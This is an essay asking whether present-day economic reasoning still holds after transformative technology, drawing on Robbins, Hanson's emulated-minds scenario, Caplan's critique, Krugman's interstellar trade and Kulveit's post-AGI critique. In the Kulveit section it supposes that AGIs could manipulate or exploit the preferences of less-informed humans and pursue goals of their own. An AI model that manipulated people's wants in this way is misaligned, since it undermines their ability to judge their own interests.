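# Does present-day economic logic apply to radically more advanced technology?

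## What economic logic claims and where the question arises

People who think about the long-term future often use economic logic, which means predicting choices from scarcity, costs, incentives and exchange. They apply it to people or machines in societies that may differ enormously from our own. Economists developed this logic over a few centuries by studying farms, factories and markets. It is an open question whether it would still give the right answers after a change in technology much larger than any on record.

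An argument about meat, which has run mostly on blogs and forums, shows what is at stake. If people settle space, will they take animal farming with them? Many futurists assume not, according to *Space settlers will favour meat alternatives*: by then the practice will look antiquated. The economic version of that guess is that cultivated meat, which producers grow from cells without slaughtering an animal, will become cheaper than the ordinary kind and replace it. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, was less sure, and put the chance that anyone develops cultivated meat at 80 percent and the chance that it then displaces factory farming at 70 percent, which multiply to 56. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* (2026) keeps the 80, cuts the 70 to 40 and arrives at 32 percent, on the ground that whatever makes cultivated meat cheap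 will make animal meat cheap too. To a millionaire choosing between a year's supply at $10 and a year's supply at $10.25, the price is beside the point, and taste and habit decide. (All these numbers are guesses. The author of the lower one calls it "vibesy".)

*The future will be weirder than that* (2026) rejects the terms of the argument, claiming that no plausible future contains both transformative AI and factory farms. It argues that either AI progress slows down, or it leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field) and then to digital minds and self-replicating space probes.

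None of these writers disputes that a buyer will take the cheaper of two identical things. They disagree about whether price differences will still matter to anyone, and whether buyers of a kind we would recognise will still exist.

### Costs, margins and scarcity

In the argument about meat, price stands in for the more general idea of opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative that one gives up by using or doing something. Henderson's encyclopedia entry *Opportunity Cost* uses the example of a trip to the cinema. For somebody who would otherwise have stayed at home with a book, the opportunity cost is the money spent plus the pleasure of reading the book.

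*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* quotes Matt Reardon's opportunity-cost argument against pastures in space. He argues that a civilisation able to settle other worlds could get far higher returns from the same matter and energy than it would by making planets fit for meat-eating humans. The post asks in reply which value system defines those returns. That seems to me the right question, or at least the one economics cannot answer by itself, because an opportunity cost depends on what the person bearing it wants. Someone who wants a ranch on a distant planet more than anything else the planet could supply gives up very little, by their own values, in choosing the ranch.

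A party has a comparative advantage in making a good when it gives up less of other goods to do so than anyone else does, even if it is worse at making everything. Most arguments that the strong benefit from trading with the weak rely on this idea.

Much applied economics also assumes that the change under study is marginal, meaning too small to shift prices or general wealth much. Dietz and Hepburn (2013), in *Benefit-cost analysis of non-marginal climate and energy projects*, call this assumption normally reasonable but give cases where it may not be, such as a hydropower dam in a small economy or a global target for carbon emissions. Either could alter the growth rate that the analyst had treated as fixed. The assumption is reasonable when a supermarket starts to stock cultivated burgers, but not when the change is to a world where everyone is a millionaire and a year's meat costs $10.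 Today's prices are a poor guide to what people in that world would buy.

All of these terms depend on scarcity. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) defined economics as the study of "human behaviour as a relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". Howson, in *The Origins of Lionel Robbins's Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, says this is still the most widely used definition. Robbins was arguing against colleagues who defined economics as the study of material welfare. Their definition did not cover an orchestra's wages, although the same theory explains those wages and a sewage collector's. His definition covers the aspect of behaviour shaped by scarcity, which any kind of behaviour can have.

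People have to economise only when they have several ends, too little time and means to satisfy them all, and means with more than one possible use. Air is useful, but it is so plentiful that no one gives up anything else to breathe it. The manna that fell from heaven may have been scarce, but if the people who received it could neither exchange it nor keep it for later, they had no decision to make about it. Robbins even allowed for creatures with wants so few that every good would be free to them.

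Robbins conceded that scarcity is an "empirical accident" and not a necessity. But he thought economists could go on assuming it until somebody showed that every good people desire is available without a price, and without effort that could have gone into something else. He set this demanding test in reply to a version of the present question. Some of his contemporaries held that machine production had suspended the laws of supply and demand, and they called for a "new Economics". Robbins answered that machines had reduced the share of human effort that goes into meeting elementary needs, but that prices, costs and incomes mattered as much as ever.

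Ten-dollar meat would not have troubled him, then. The millionaire who eats it still has only twenty-four hours in the day. (Robbins also listed our lack of eternal life among the sources of scarcity, which some futurists regard as a solvable problem. Even immortals would have to decide what to do with the stars, though. Bentham's Bulldog, citing the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the number within reach at somewhere between 10^21 and 10^23, which is large but finite.)

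### Derived results, observed regularities and motives

A definition this broad is hard to refute partly because it predicts so little. Knowing that future people will face scarcity is not enough to predict whether they will eat cows. A forecast requires further premises, and people who appeal to economic logic add quite different ones, often without saying which.

Sometimes they mean a result that follows from stated assumptions. Robbins thought all genuine economic laws were of this kind, with conclusions that follow from their premises as surely as in mathematics. If the quantity of money in circulation rises and other things remain the same, the value of money must fall. Observation cannot refute this law, but it can show that the law does not fit a particular case. Robbins's example is the Currency School, a group of nineteenth-century British writers on banking. He thought their theory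 was much better than their opponents' but that it failed to win lasting acceptance because they did not count bank credit as money.

A derived result fails when one of its assumptions does not hold, and that assumption may be so ordinary that hardly anyone writes it down. Robbins wrote one down when he noted that the theory of exchange takes a legal order for granted. In the theory, Primus may get corn from Secundus by offering him wine, but not by killing him. The gains from trade that comparative advantage predicts depend on the same assumption.

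At other times "economic logic" means a regularity that has held so far. The standard example is American growth, which the economist Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) describes as stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. A chart in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares income per person since 1870 with a 2 percent line, and even the Great Depression and the wartime recovery look like a dip and a rebound around it. At that rate income doubles about every 35 years and grows almost twentyfold in 150. This regularity is an observed pattern that no theorem requires, and it would fail if the causes behind it changed.

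Robbins was scathing about people who mistook such facts for laws. He imagined a researcher who measured the demand for herrings in 1907–08 and found an elasticity of 1.3, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raised sales by about 1.3 percent. Demand for herrings depends on fashion, incomes, transport, the supply of other foods, discoveries in cookery and even the customers' theological views, so Robbins saw no reason to expect the figure to hold in another market or year. He did allow such estimates some use for the immediate future, and a century and a half of income growth is surely better evidence than herring sales from 1907–08.

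However, even people with long experience of fitting curves can misjudge where one will level off. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes the forecaster Theodore Modis, who reckons he has probably fitted more S-curves (slow start, rapid rise, levelling off) than anyone in history. In 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 percent. In the United States it is now about 92 percent and still rising.

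The remaining meaning concerns motives such as profit, saving money and self-interest. An example is the claim that "a meat company will switch to vats as soon as vats are cheaper". Robbins insisted that economic theory does not assume such motives. Its agents can be pure egoists, pure altruists, pure ascetics or, much more likely, some mixture, and a customer who pays a little extra to a baker he likes does not violate any economic law. This defends the theory but does not help the forecaster, who cannot conclude that farms will close because vats are cheaper without assuming that owners, shoppers and legislators care more about cost than about their other concerns.

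A forecast based on economic motives fails when decision-makers want something else enough to pay for it. In an example Bentham's Bulldog takes from the philosopher William MacAskill, Britain abolished slavery while the industry was profitable and growing, and spent about 40 percent of the treasury's annual expenditure compensating slave owners. But motives can be hard to identify, even in the present. Several US states have banned cultivated meat. Bentham's Bulldog connects the bans with disgust and the culture war, while a passage quoted in *The future will be weirder than that*, which disagrees with the passage's forecast, attributes them mainly to the farm lobby. If the lobby is responsible, the bans are an example of economic self-interest rather than an exception to it.

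### What "non-linear" change can mean

The other half of the question is just as ambiguous. Strictly speaking, an income that grows at a steady 2 percent a year is already non-linear, since the yearly gain in dollars keeps rising. Writers who expect a non-linear future mean something stronger, though they differ on what.

One possibility is faster growth. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will make growth accelerate, although he expects weak links (tasks that hold back total output because other tasks cannot replace them) to slow the acceleration. An economy growing at 20 percent a year would double in under four years, compared with 35 years at 2 percent. *The future will be weirder than that* illustrates faster growth with a story from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which changes only the pace of real history. A person lives in England from 1520 to 2020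 but experiences the five centuries as five years. In the fourth year, railways appear in January and aircraft in November.

The dispute about whether growth will speed up is partly about which curve describes it. Fisher and Severini trace this dispute through a long argument between Modis and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil accepts that each single technology levels off, but holds that the next one takes over and climbs more steeply, so the whole series is exponential. Modis replies that what looks exponential is the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil thinks they differ only about how long the levelling off will take. That is a smaller disagreement than the rhetoric on either side suggests, but data from the steep part of the curve cannot easily settle it.

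A sudden advance far above the past trend is usually called a discontinuity, and its size can be measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose incomes have been growing at 2 percent a year, rise by 22 percent in a single year, and then go back to growing at 2 percent. The growth rate is the same before and after, but about ten years of progress have arrived in one, so laws and habits have one year to adjust instead of about ten. If only one country or company makes the jump, it ends up a decade ahead of everyone else.

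Technology also creates new options, which nobody could previously have chosen at any price. The richest person alive in 1850 could not buy a plane ticket. New options can appear without unusually fast growth. Electric light, aircraft, antibiotics and the internet all arrived while American income kept growing at its usual 2 percent a year. Faster growth would not necessarily bring new options either, since an economy could in principle just produce more of the same goods.

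They matter to economic logic because they change what the best alternative is. One commenter on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* imagines a company that wants to mine Venus. It could make the planet habitable for human miners, or it could build robots that tolerate the place as it is, and the robots will not want dinner. The question about meat disappears without any change in the price of meat or in anyone's taste for it. (The commenter does not think the argument bulletproof, since regulation might oblige the company to send people anyway.)

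People who think that standard economics carries over rely mainly on derived results. They tend to picture the future as faster growth, in which quantities change, perhaps hugely, but people still face scarcity and choice. Those who think its assumptions will fail give more weight to new options, and above all to new kinds of agent, because a mind that can be copied, or that wants things no human wants, would change premises and motives as well as rates. A third camp relies on observed regularities, and expects few large jumps and any acceleration in growth to be gradual enough for history to remain a guide. People often trust both the theory and the trend, but Robbins trusted the theory a great deal and the trend hardly at all.

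## The view that standard economics still applies

Robbins thought economic laws would hold in any society that faced scarcity, but he did not use them to describe a society that did not yet exist. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, does so in *The Age of Em* (2016). The book describes a world run by ems, which are hypothetical computer emulations of particular human brains. Ems can do jobs, and their owners can copy them. Hanson starts from that one technology and predicts wages, the layout of cities, the size of firms and many details of social life, including that ems will swear.

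### One technology and ordinary theory

Hanson compares his method to economic history. Historians have documents and artefacts, but these leave gaps, which historians fill with theory whether or not they admit it. He told Fitch in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future* that he studies the future in much the same way, but with less evidence to constrain him. He relies on assumptions instead of documents. He supposes that one technology works, keeps everything else as standard as he can, and asks what ordinary social science would predict.

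He deliberately relies on familiar ideas. Brain emulation is a stock idea in science fiction, and he tries to use only the basic consensus results of each field he borrows from. His unusual step is to combine the two. He fears that someone who invented both the scenario and the social science would lose touch with anyone able to correct their mistakes.

Hanson does not offer the result as a forecast in the usual sense, and according to Fitch, he puts the odds that the book is completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. He told Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that a scenario is worth the trouble if it has at least a 1 percent chance of happening, because if the future deserves a hundred books, such a scenario deserves one of them.

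An em would need cheap parallel computers, a very fine scan of a brain, and a model of how each type of brain cell turns input signals into output signals. Nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks. Similarly, a person can run old software on a new computer by emulating the old one, without reading the code. Hanson therefore treats ems as closed boxes. Owners can copy them, erase them and run them fast or slow, but they cannot merge two copies, cut out the musical part or make more than small adjustments.

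Hanson also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He starts there because he thinks economists predict best when they can apply supply and demand. In a talk on the same subject, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012), he said he was not predicting that regulation would vanish. He describes the world after it has settled down because an equilibrium is easier to analyse than a transition. Where people today do something for reasons nobody fully understands, such as swearing, he assumes they will keep doing it.

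Hanson compares this to looking for his keys under the lamppost, which he says theorists usually do. The comparison is fair. He has chosen the conditions under which standard theory works best, so the book can show how much the theory implies under those conditions, but not how likely they are.

### How copying lowers wages

The core of the book is its argument about wages, illustrated here with invented round numbers. Suppose a good software engineer earns $100,000 a year, and running an em of that engineer at human speed costs $5,000 a year in hardware, energy, cooling and space. The first company with a working em can rent it out for $90,000 a year and make a profit of $85,000.

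It takes more than twenty years to raise and train another human engineer, but very little time to copy a file. The company makes a thousand copies, then a million. A rival scans a different engineer and charges $80,000. As long as the rent is above about $5,000, somebody gains by adding another copy, so the number of copies grows and the rent falls to that level. (An economist would say that the supply of labour has become highly elastic, meaning that a tiny rise in pay above cost brings in almost any number of extra workers.) In a mailing-list message from 2000, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, Hanson conceded that patents could keep the rent higher for a time, but he expected the premium to shrink as competitors found substitutes.

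Bayesian Investor (2016), reviewing the book, asked whether em wages would be 1 percent or 50 percent above subsistence, which on these numbers means $5,050 or $7,500. The answer depends on how well ems can restrain competition among themselves, which supply and demand alone will not determine.

The human engineer now competes with a worker that costs $5,000 a year. If she needs $20,000 a year for food and rent, she cannot live on her wage, however talented she is. Hanson calls this prediction very robust and says only draconian worldwide intervention could prevent the outcome.

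Wages may rise before they fall. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a formal model in which expensive computers first take the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage. People keep the rest, and their wages rise because the machines make their work more valuable. Once computers can do most jobs, they lower wages by replacing workers more than they raise them, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. If the $5,000 annual running cost halved every two years, so would pay. Because the model predicts rising wages in the early stages of automation, a long history of automation with rising wages is weak evidence against a later fall.

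None of this requires a brain scan. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument for AGI (AI able to do all the cognitive work people do), using a standard production function:

$$Y = A L^a K^b$$

Here $Y$ is total output, $A$ the level of technology, $L$ labour and $K$ capital, while $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers that add up to at most 1. In a competitive market a worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is $aAL^{a-1}K^b$. Since $a$ is less than 1, the wage falls as $L$ grows and $K$ stays fixed. If $a$ and $b$ are both one half, again for illustration, a hundred times as much labour gives ten times the output and a tenth of the wage.

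If capital also grew a hundredfold, output would rise a hundredfold and the wage in this formula would not fall. But while an em that costs $5,000 a year brings in $90,000, a dollar spent on em hardware earns far more than a dollar spent on lathes. Investors would therefore favor ems until the two returns were equal, and by then an em's pay would be close to its cost.

### Growth, and who gets the proceeds

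In this picture, workers are poor while the economy booms. At present, factories can make machines quickly but nobody can make workers quickly, and a worker with a thousand machines produces little more than one with five hundred, so the supply of workers limits growth. Hanson argues that this limit would disappear if factories could make workers too. He thinks the world economy, which he says doubles about every fifteen years, could then double every month or even every week.

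For the book he settled on a doubling time of a month, for two reasons. First, he extrapolated from the speed-up between earlier growth modes (long periods of roughly steady doubling, such as the farming era). The second reason, which Bryan Caplan quotes in a review on the economics website Econlib, is that 3D printers can print about half their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks, though this estimate leaves out mines, power stations and planning permission.

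Fast growth is also supposed to support the humans. They start out owning all the land, shares and buildings, and Hanson expects investments to grow with the economy. If the economy doubles every month, $1,000 invested becomes about $4.1 million in a year. The argument doesn't cover people who own nothing when the ems arrive.

Bill Woolsey, commenting on the review, asked what all these ems would produce, and for whom. Hanson answered that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy and cooling. Woolsey was still puzzled, since Thomas Malthus had argued that population outgrows output because people want sex and children, and no such drive would make ems multiply. Commenting on a later post, he asked why human owners would let so many resources go into making more ems.

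Under Hanson's assumptions, the em population can grow huge without any owner wanting it to, because each owner adds copies as long as copies are profitable. This depends heavily on the assumption of competition. Economic theory doesn't rule out a government that caps copying or a cartel of em owners, and either could hold wages far above cost.

Much of the rest of the book applies similar reasoning to smaller questions. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed. Faster ems also notice shorter signal delays, even when signals travel at the speed of light. Two ems running 16 times faster than humans can share a virtual meeting without noticeable delay if their hardware is within about 1,000 kilometres, but at 256 times human speed the limit is about 60 kilometres. He concludes that ems will crowd into dense cities, with the fastest at the centre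 on the most expensive land.

He also imagines a plumber who works two hours a day. Every morning the plumber's owner makes a thousand copies. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor takes the rest of the day off and remembers a life of leisure.

### Coal tits and ants

Hanson's ems remember being human, so it makes sense that theories about humans would apply to them. Gordon Tullock, another economist at George Mason, tried the same economic tools on creatures that have never bought or sold anything.

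In 1971 Gordon Tullock wrote about the coal tit, a small bird that hunts for grubs hidden in pine cones. Liberty Matters' *Giving Thanks for Gordon* (2017) explains that the bird mostly returns to places where it has found plenty of grubs, and sometimes looks elsewhere. Searching a poor tree takes time the bird could spend on a better one, so it faces an opportunity cost even though it faces no price. It need not calculate anything, because natural selection has favoured birds that are "hungry, lazy, and curious", and such birds search about as well as a careful shopper would.

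Later experiments put animals in situations more like shopping. In *Demand curves for animal consumers*, Kagel, Battalio and colleagues found that animals took less of a good as its price rose, even when the experimenters compensated them for the lost purchasing power.

Ants are a harder case, because a colony has to coordinate. Leeson's *Coordination without Command* retells Tullock's description of nests with up to half a million adults. Some ants collect nectar, others hunt insects, and others nurse the young, guard the nest or maintain the roads. Some species farm fungus on a mulch of leaves, which is a capital investment. According to Hafer's *The Economics of Non-Human Societies*, Tullock's explanation is that each insect has something like a built-in preference function, and that its actions change the surroundings the others respond to. Liberty Matters' *Thinking and Doing* (2017)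 points out that an ant nest has no property rights or prices, and that the test of a good decision is survival instead of profit.

So opportunity cost does apply to minds very unlike ours, but Tullock had to give up the assumption of market equilibrium to show this. Gary Becker, who applied economics to marriage and crime, relied on maximising behaviour, market equilibrium and stable preferences. Liberty Matters observes that Tullock kept only maximising behaviour explicitly, and stable preferences by implication.

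Economic tools can also give the wrong answer if we don't know the ants' actual preferences. If ants were self-interested, we would expect many to free-ride by eating without working, and large soldier ants to often take food from small fungus farmers. Neither is a serious problem in a real nest. Leeson, following Tullock, explains that ants inherit a disposition to cooperate, which is a biological fact that price theory could not have revealed.

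### Interest at the speed of light

Paul Krugman extended the theory in another direction, keeping the merchants fairly ordinary and changing the physics. *The Theory of Interstellar Trade* (Krugman 2010), which he wrote in 1978 and calls "a serious analysis of a ridiculous subject", concerns trade between Earth and a distant planet called Trantor. The interest on a cargo depends on how long it is in transit, but less time passes on a fast ship than on the planets. Krugman therefore asks whether the merchant should calculate interest by the ship's clock or the planets' clocks.

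If a voyage takes $n$ years by the planets' clocks, it takes $n\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}$ years on board, where $v$ is the ship's speed and $c$ the speed of light. In an invented example, Trantor is 30 light years away and the ship travels at 60 percent of the speed of light, so the round trip takes 100 years by the planets' clocks and 80 by the ship's. A Trantorian merchant spends a million credits on the ship and its cargo when the interest rate is 3 percent. At that rate, a million credits grows to 10.6 million over 80 years and 19.2 million over 100.

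Suppose the return cargo sells for 15 million. The voyage was a loss, because the merchant could have stayed at home and bought a bond that would now be worth 19.2 million after earning interest on Trantor for 100 years. The voyage made money by the ship's clock, but the bond's interest doesn't depend on that clock, so the planets' clocks are the right ones to use.

Krugman calls this his first fundamental theorem of interstellar trade. It also holds for a merchant who travels one way and settles on Earth. The merchant could have bought a bond on Trantor and sold the claim to someone leaving Earth for Trantor, who would pay according to the bond's value when they arrived.

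His second theorem is that interest rates on the two planets will be equal. An investor can ship goods to Earth, put the proceeds into Earth bonds for some years and ship goods back. Competition should make the return on this equal to the return on a Trantorian bond held for the whole period, and it follows algebraically that the two interest rates are the same.

Both theorems assume that the planets share an inertial frame, which roughly means that they are not moving relative to each other. This is close enough to true for nearby stars. Scientific American's *Krugman’s Theory of Interstellar Trade* gives their typical relative speeds as 10 to 40 kilometres a second, and at 40, clocks on two such planets would drift apart by less than half a minute in a century.

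"The Theory of Interstellar Trade" is probably the best single example for people who think that economics carries over. Time behaves in an unfamiliar way, but the answer still comes from asking what else the merchant could have done with the money. However, Krugman's result depends on assuming that investors foresee prices perfectly, that shipping is competitive (for much of the proof), and that someone on Trantor will honour a bond after a century.

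Krugman also takes the interest rate as given. Marginal Revolution's *The theory of interstellar trade* (2008) discusses how fast travel might change that rate. Someone could leave a penny in a savings account, fly very fast and return a billionaire after experiencing little time on board. If people can shorten the wait by paying for rocket fuel, many more of them may want to save, which would presumably push interest rates down. Krugman's rule about clocks would still hold, but interest rates estimated from Earth's history might be badly wrong.

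### Caplan's objections

Caplan, Hanson's colleague and self-described best friend, accepts the wage argument but disagrees with much of the rest. He wrote at Econlib that the Malthusian model has been a "colossal failure" for biological humans but finally applies once people can copy minds like software. In an earlier Econlib exchange, he described it as a shared conclusion that wages would fall to subsistence while humans lived well on their land, capital and robots.

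Caplan's main objection is about which humans get copied. Hanson often reasons that because ems are copies of humans, they will behave as humans do in the same situation. But Hanson also expects most ems to descend from a few hundred people. In his review, Caplan asked why companies would not pick the most "robot-like" people available, humble workaholics with little personal life. In a later post, Econlib (2016), he said that the whole analysis depends on this choice and that "there is absolutely no simple standard academic theory of that".

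He also expects most ems to be slaves in effect, and Caplan (2016) lays out why. Most people will not regard ems as human, so the law will not either. Humans will decide at first which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in. With no moral or legal barrier, the only selfish reason to avoid slavery is that owners do not know what their workers can do, and so punish people for missing targets they could never have met. Ems remove that problem. An owner can run a few dozen copies under threat of death, see what they achieve, and hold every other copy to the same standard. (Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome.)

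In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that most people in history have not been slaves, even where competition was fierce. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical work. He thinks the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and doubts that torture would improve their output.

In a rejoinder at Econlib (2016), Caplan says he thinks fear would motivate emulated workers if they were not free to quit. The research on motivation that Hanson relies on mostly covers people who can resign. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not, and they built a bomb quickly in fear of their lives.

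That is one case, and the scientists may have had other motives, but Caplan is right about the gap in the research. Hanson tried to fill it by studying the economics of slavery. In *The Future of Slavery* he distinguishes full control, in which an owner dictates actions and enforces them with pain, from looser arrangements that leave the slave some discretion and income. Owners used full control in mines, galleys and cotton fields. They more often used looser arrangements for complex jobs, which required care and initiative. Em jobs would mostly be complex, so he expects full control to be rare.

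Some of the history in that post is unreliable. Hansen (2016), a different person from Hanson, objected in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* that some of its statements are wrong. For instance, Hanson puts the share of slaves in the American South at about 10 percent, but the 1860 census counted nearly four million among some twelve million people in the slave states.

To show that slavery would be rare, Hanson has to show that forced labour leaves owners worse off, not just society as a whole. Hornbeck and Logan (2023), in *One Giant Leap*, estimate that emancipation raised American productivity by 35 percent once the costs to enslaved people are counted. But owners did not bear those costs, and an article at Econlib puts their average return at 8 to 10 percent, about the same as on other capital.

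His own wage result supports him somewhat here, as a commenter on his post noticed. If ems earn 0.1 percent above subsistence, an owner who takes the whole surplus from a $5,000 em gains $5 a year, and has to pay for guards and punishments out of that. Slavery would be profitable only if fear made ems produce more. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, doubted that human owners could even monitor their ems. If ems run about a thousand times faster than humans, an owner who checks on them once a day sees them once every three or four of their years. Caplan could reply that the owner would put other ems in charge, but those would need monitoring too.

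Hanson concedes that full control would probably be efficient for some jobs, and that copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector. He also says he cannot offer much assurance that attitudes to slavery will stay as they are.

The two then tried to measure how much the disagreement mattered. Caplan had said that if he was right about docility and slavery, at least 90 percent of the book's details were wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. Caplan judged 23 statements from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and called the book 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson set four aside and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63 percent. By his count, six of the 12 came from a single premise about personality, that ems would be robot-like, and without those the figure was 31 percent. The sample is tiny, and both men had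 a stake in the result.

Hanson defends his premise by saying that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research suggesting that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He also points out that workers can become more submissive and remain recognisably human. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and historians still understand them by analogy with people today. This makes the extreme version of Caplan's scenario less likely, but we can't infer from it how docile the chosen few hundred would be, and Caplan cited no research that shows this either.

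Caplan said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the present rate of economic growth. He argued that a faster economy meets more obstacles in less time, from zoning to shortages of key resources, and accused Hanson of "mechanically applying standard growth theory" to a case it was never designed for. Hanson answered that the same argument would have ruled out the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. His reply is a good reason not to dismiss faster growth, but it does little to support a doubling time of one month. Hanson himself calls the extrapolation from past eras a weak clue.

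The wage result holds whether ems are Caplan's slaves or Hanson's employees. Either way, they live on roughly the cost of their hardware, as long as copying stays cheap and competition stays open. The predictions about how ems live, organise and spend their time are much less secure, since they depend on whom companies choose to copy and how they treat the copies.

They also depend on the em being a closed box, which companies can copy but not edit. Tom West, another commenter on Caplan's review, suggested that engineers would keep an em's intellect and remove its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part responsible for self-awareness that engineers could remove and leave the rest working. West agreed that this is true today, but could not imagine engineers learning to emulate a whole brain without also learning to alter it, since they would have an endless supply of minds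 to experiment on. If West is right, companies could edit an em's wants as well as copy them, and the habits of present-day workers would be a poor guide to how an em would behave.

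## The view that the assumptions of economics will fail

Many of Hanson's predictions would fail if companies could edit what an em wants, but his readers would know which assumption was wrong. In *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2026) complains that most economic writing about life after AGI rests on assumptions so basic that nobody states them. He calls most of this work irrelevant or actively misleading, and thinks it leaves people more confused than if they admitted that the subject is hard to think about.

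Kulveit's argument starts from how economists build models. They describe an economy of billions of people with perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. Kulveit calls this a projection, a word map-makers use in a similar way. Mercator's projection works well enough for crossing Kenya, but it makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, which is really some fourteen times larger. The arithmetic is correct in both places. Kulveit likewise thinks that the mathematics in economics papers is usually right, and that the hard part is choosing what to leave out. Economists learned what they could safely leave out by studying human economies, but after AGI those details may matter.

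Kulveit also suspects that economists often reach a conclusion by intuition and then pick a model that delivers it. So many models are possible that a colleague with different intuitions could have found equally sound mathematics for a different conclusion. The original conclusion may still be true, but the equations support it less than they appear to. He says this criticism isn't new, and cites the economist Paul Romer's 2016 attack on macroeconomics. He names two targets, Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* and Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, but does not show in detail that either goes wrong.

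He concedes that economists have mostly been right to assume that the basic structure of the economy will stay the same. When technologists expected free access to most human knowledge and instant contact with almost anyone to transform society, economists who made that assumption were mostly right.

### What economists take as given

In standard models, only people consume. Firms seek profit, but the profit goes to owners and workers, who spend it on things they want, so economists can treat a rise in output as benefiting someone. Kulveit argues that if AIs came to own capital and have their own goals, their spending should probably count as consumption too. Output could then grow enormously without people getting any more of it.

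Even GDP would depend on who counts as a consumer. Suppose again that Hanson's em costs $5,000 a year to run, and that all of this goes on electricity. GDP excludes inputs that firms use up in making other goods, so if the em is a machine, its electricity adds nothing further to GDP. If the em is a worker who earns $5,000 and spends it on electricity, that spending is consumption, and GDP is $5,000 higher. With a billion ems, the difference is $5 trillion a year. This problem would invalidate a claim that growth will make people better off, but not necessarily a forecast of how many machines there will be or what human workers will earn, because the physical economy is identical in both cases.

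Economists also tend to treat preferences as fairly stable and self-interested, and to leave explaining them to other fields. Robbins took people's ends as given, and most macroeconomists have followed him. If a shopper's tastes don't change, an economist can attribute a change in what she buys to prices or income, and can treat the purchase as evidence that it made her better off.

Kulveit compares people living among AGIs to a five-year-old living with her parents. The parents can change what she wants by coercion or manipulation, but often they just point out consequences or introduce her to something new. She also knows much less than they do, so an unscrupulous adult could easily exploit her. The law protects children from some of this influence, and Kulveit thinks adults may need similar protection. He asks readers to imagine someone trying to do the macroeconomics of children aged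 ten and under. Economists in that position could no longer assume, as classical liberals do, that people are good judges of their own interests.

A commenter on the post partly agreed, but pointed out that modern societies already protect people from addiction and similar traps while remaining broadly liberal. The analogy has another gap, because an adult could ask a rival AI for a second opinion, while a five-year-old cannot hire other parents to check on her own. A second opinion would help unless the rival's goals also led it to push the adult in the same direction.

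Most models also assume secure property rights. Robbins at least mentioned this assumption when he ruled out Primus killing Secundus for his corn. Kulveit argues that a property right often physically consists of a row in a database run by a state or a company. The row has value because the state is able and willing to find and punish people who ignore it. The humans in Hanson's scenario, who live on their shares while the ems do the work, depend on such records. Colonial and totalitarian governments have taken property from many people who held valid legal title. An economist who assumes that ownership will be stable is therefore making a political forecast, perhaps without realizing it.

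Ronald Coase explained in 1937 that companies exist because it is sometimes cheaper to give orders to an employee than to find, negotiate with and check on an outside supplier. A firm grows until the two costs are equal for the next task. Suppose that organising a piece of legal work costs a company $100 if it goes outside and $80 if it uses its own staff, so it keeps a legal department. If AI cuts these costs to $10 and $8, the company still keeps the department, but if AI cuts them to $5 and $40, the company closes it. Kulveit thinks that AI may greatly reduce both costs, and that firms could therefore become larger, smaller or hard to tell apart from the markets around them. Coase's reasoning still works in all of these cases, but it gives us no reason to expect future industries to be made up of firms like today's.

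An economist has to count the competitors in a market to judge whether it is competitive. If a thousand copies of one AI bid in an auction, there may be a thousand bidders or only one, depending on whether the copies coordinate. Hanson's argument about wages could fail if all the copies acted as a single seller. His assumption that ems cannot merge keeps the counting manageable. Kulveit points out that AGI systems may be able to fork and merge as well as multiply, and that nobody has settled what counts as a single system.

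The assumption with the largest effect on forecasts is probably that capital differs from labour. On this assumption, capital is what people make, own and accumulate, while labour is work that people do and nobody can own. This division suits a farm with a tractor, since the tractor makes few decisions and cannot learn a new job, and nobody can quickly produce another farmer. It suits a slave economy much less well, because owners could count workers among their assets. An AGI might multiply like capital, make decisions like a worker, and also learn and invent.

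Whether an economist counts machines as labour or as capital can reverse a prediction about wages. In the earlier example with Epoch AI's production function, a hundred times as much labour cut the wage to a tenth. If the economist counts the same machines as a hundredfold increase in capital instead, human wages rise tenfold.

In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham uses the same kind of production function and counts AGI as labour. He starts with 100 million AGIs, each able to replace one human worker, and lets their number double every year. He gives labour two thirds of national income and says that output would grow by a third each year even before capital increased. That figure looks like a mistake and too low, because doubling labour in his formula multiplies output by $2^{2/3}$, a rise of about 59 percent. As capital grows too, he expects output to roughly double every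 year, until a resource such as land, energy or minerals runs short.

Slow adoption would help less than one might expect. Cunningham supposes that each year the economy closes only 3.5 percent of the gap between what it produces and what it could produce, which would leave half of any gap after 20 years. After five annual doublings, potential output is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5 percent of a gap that large would add more than the entire output of the original economy.

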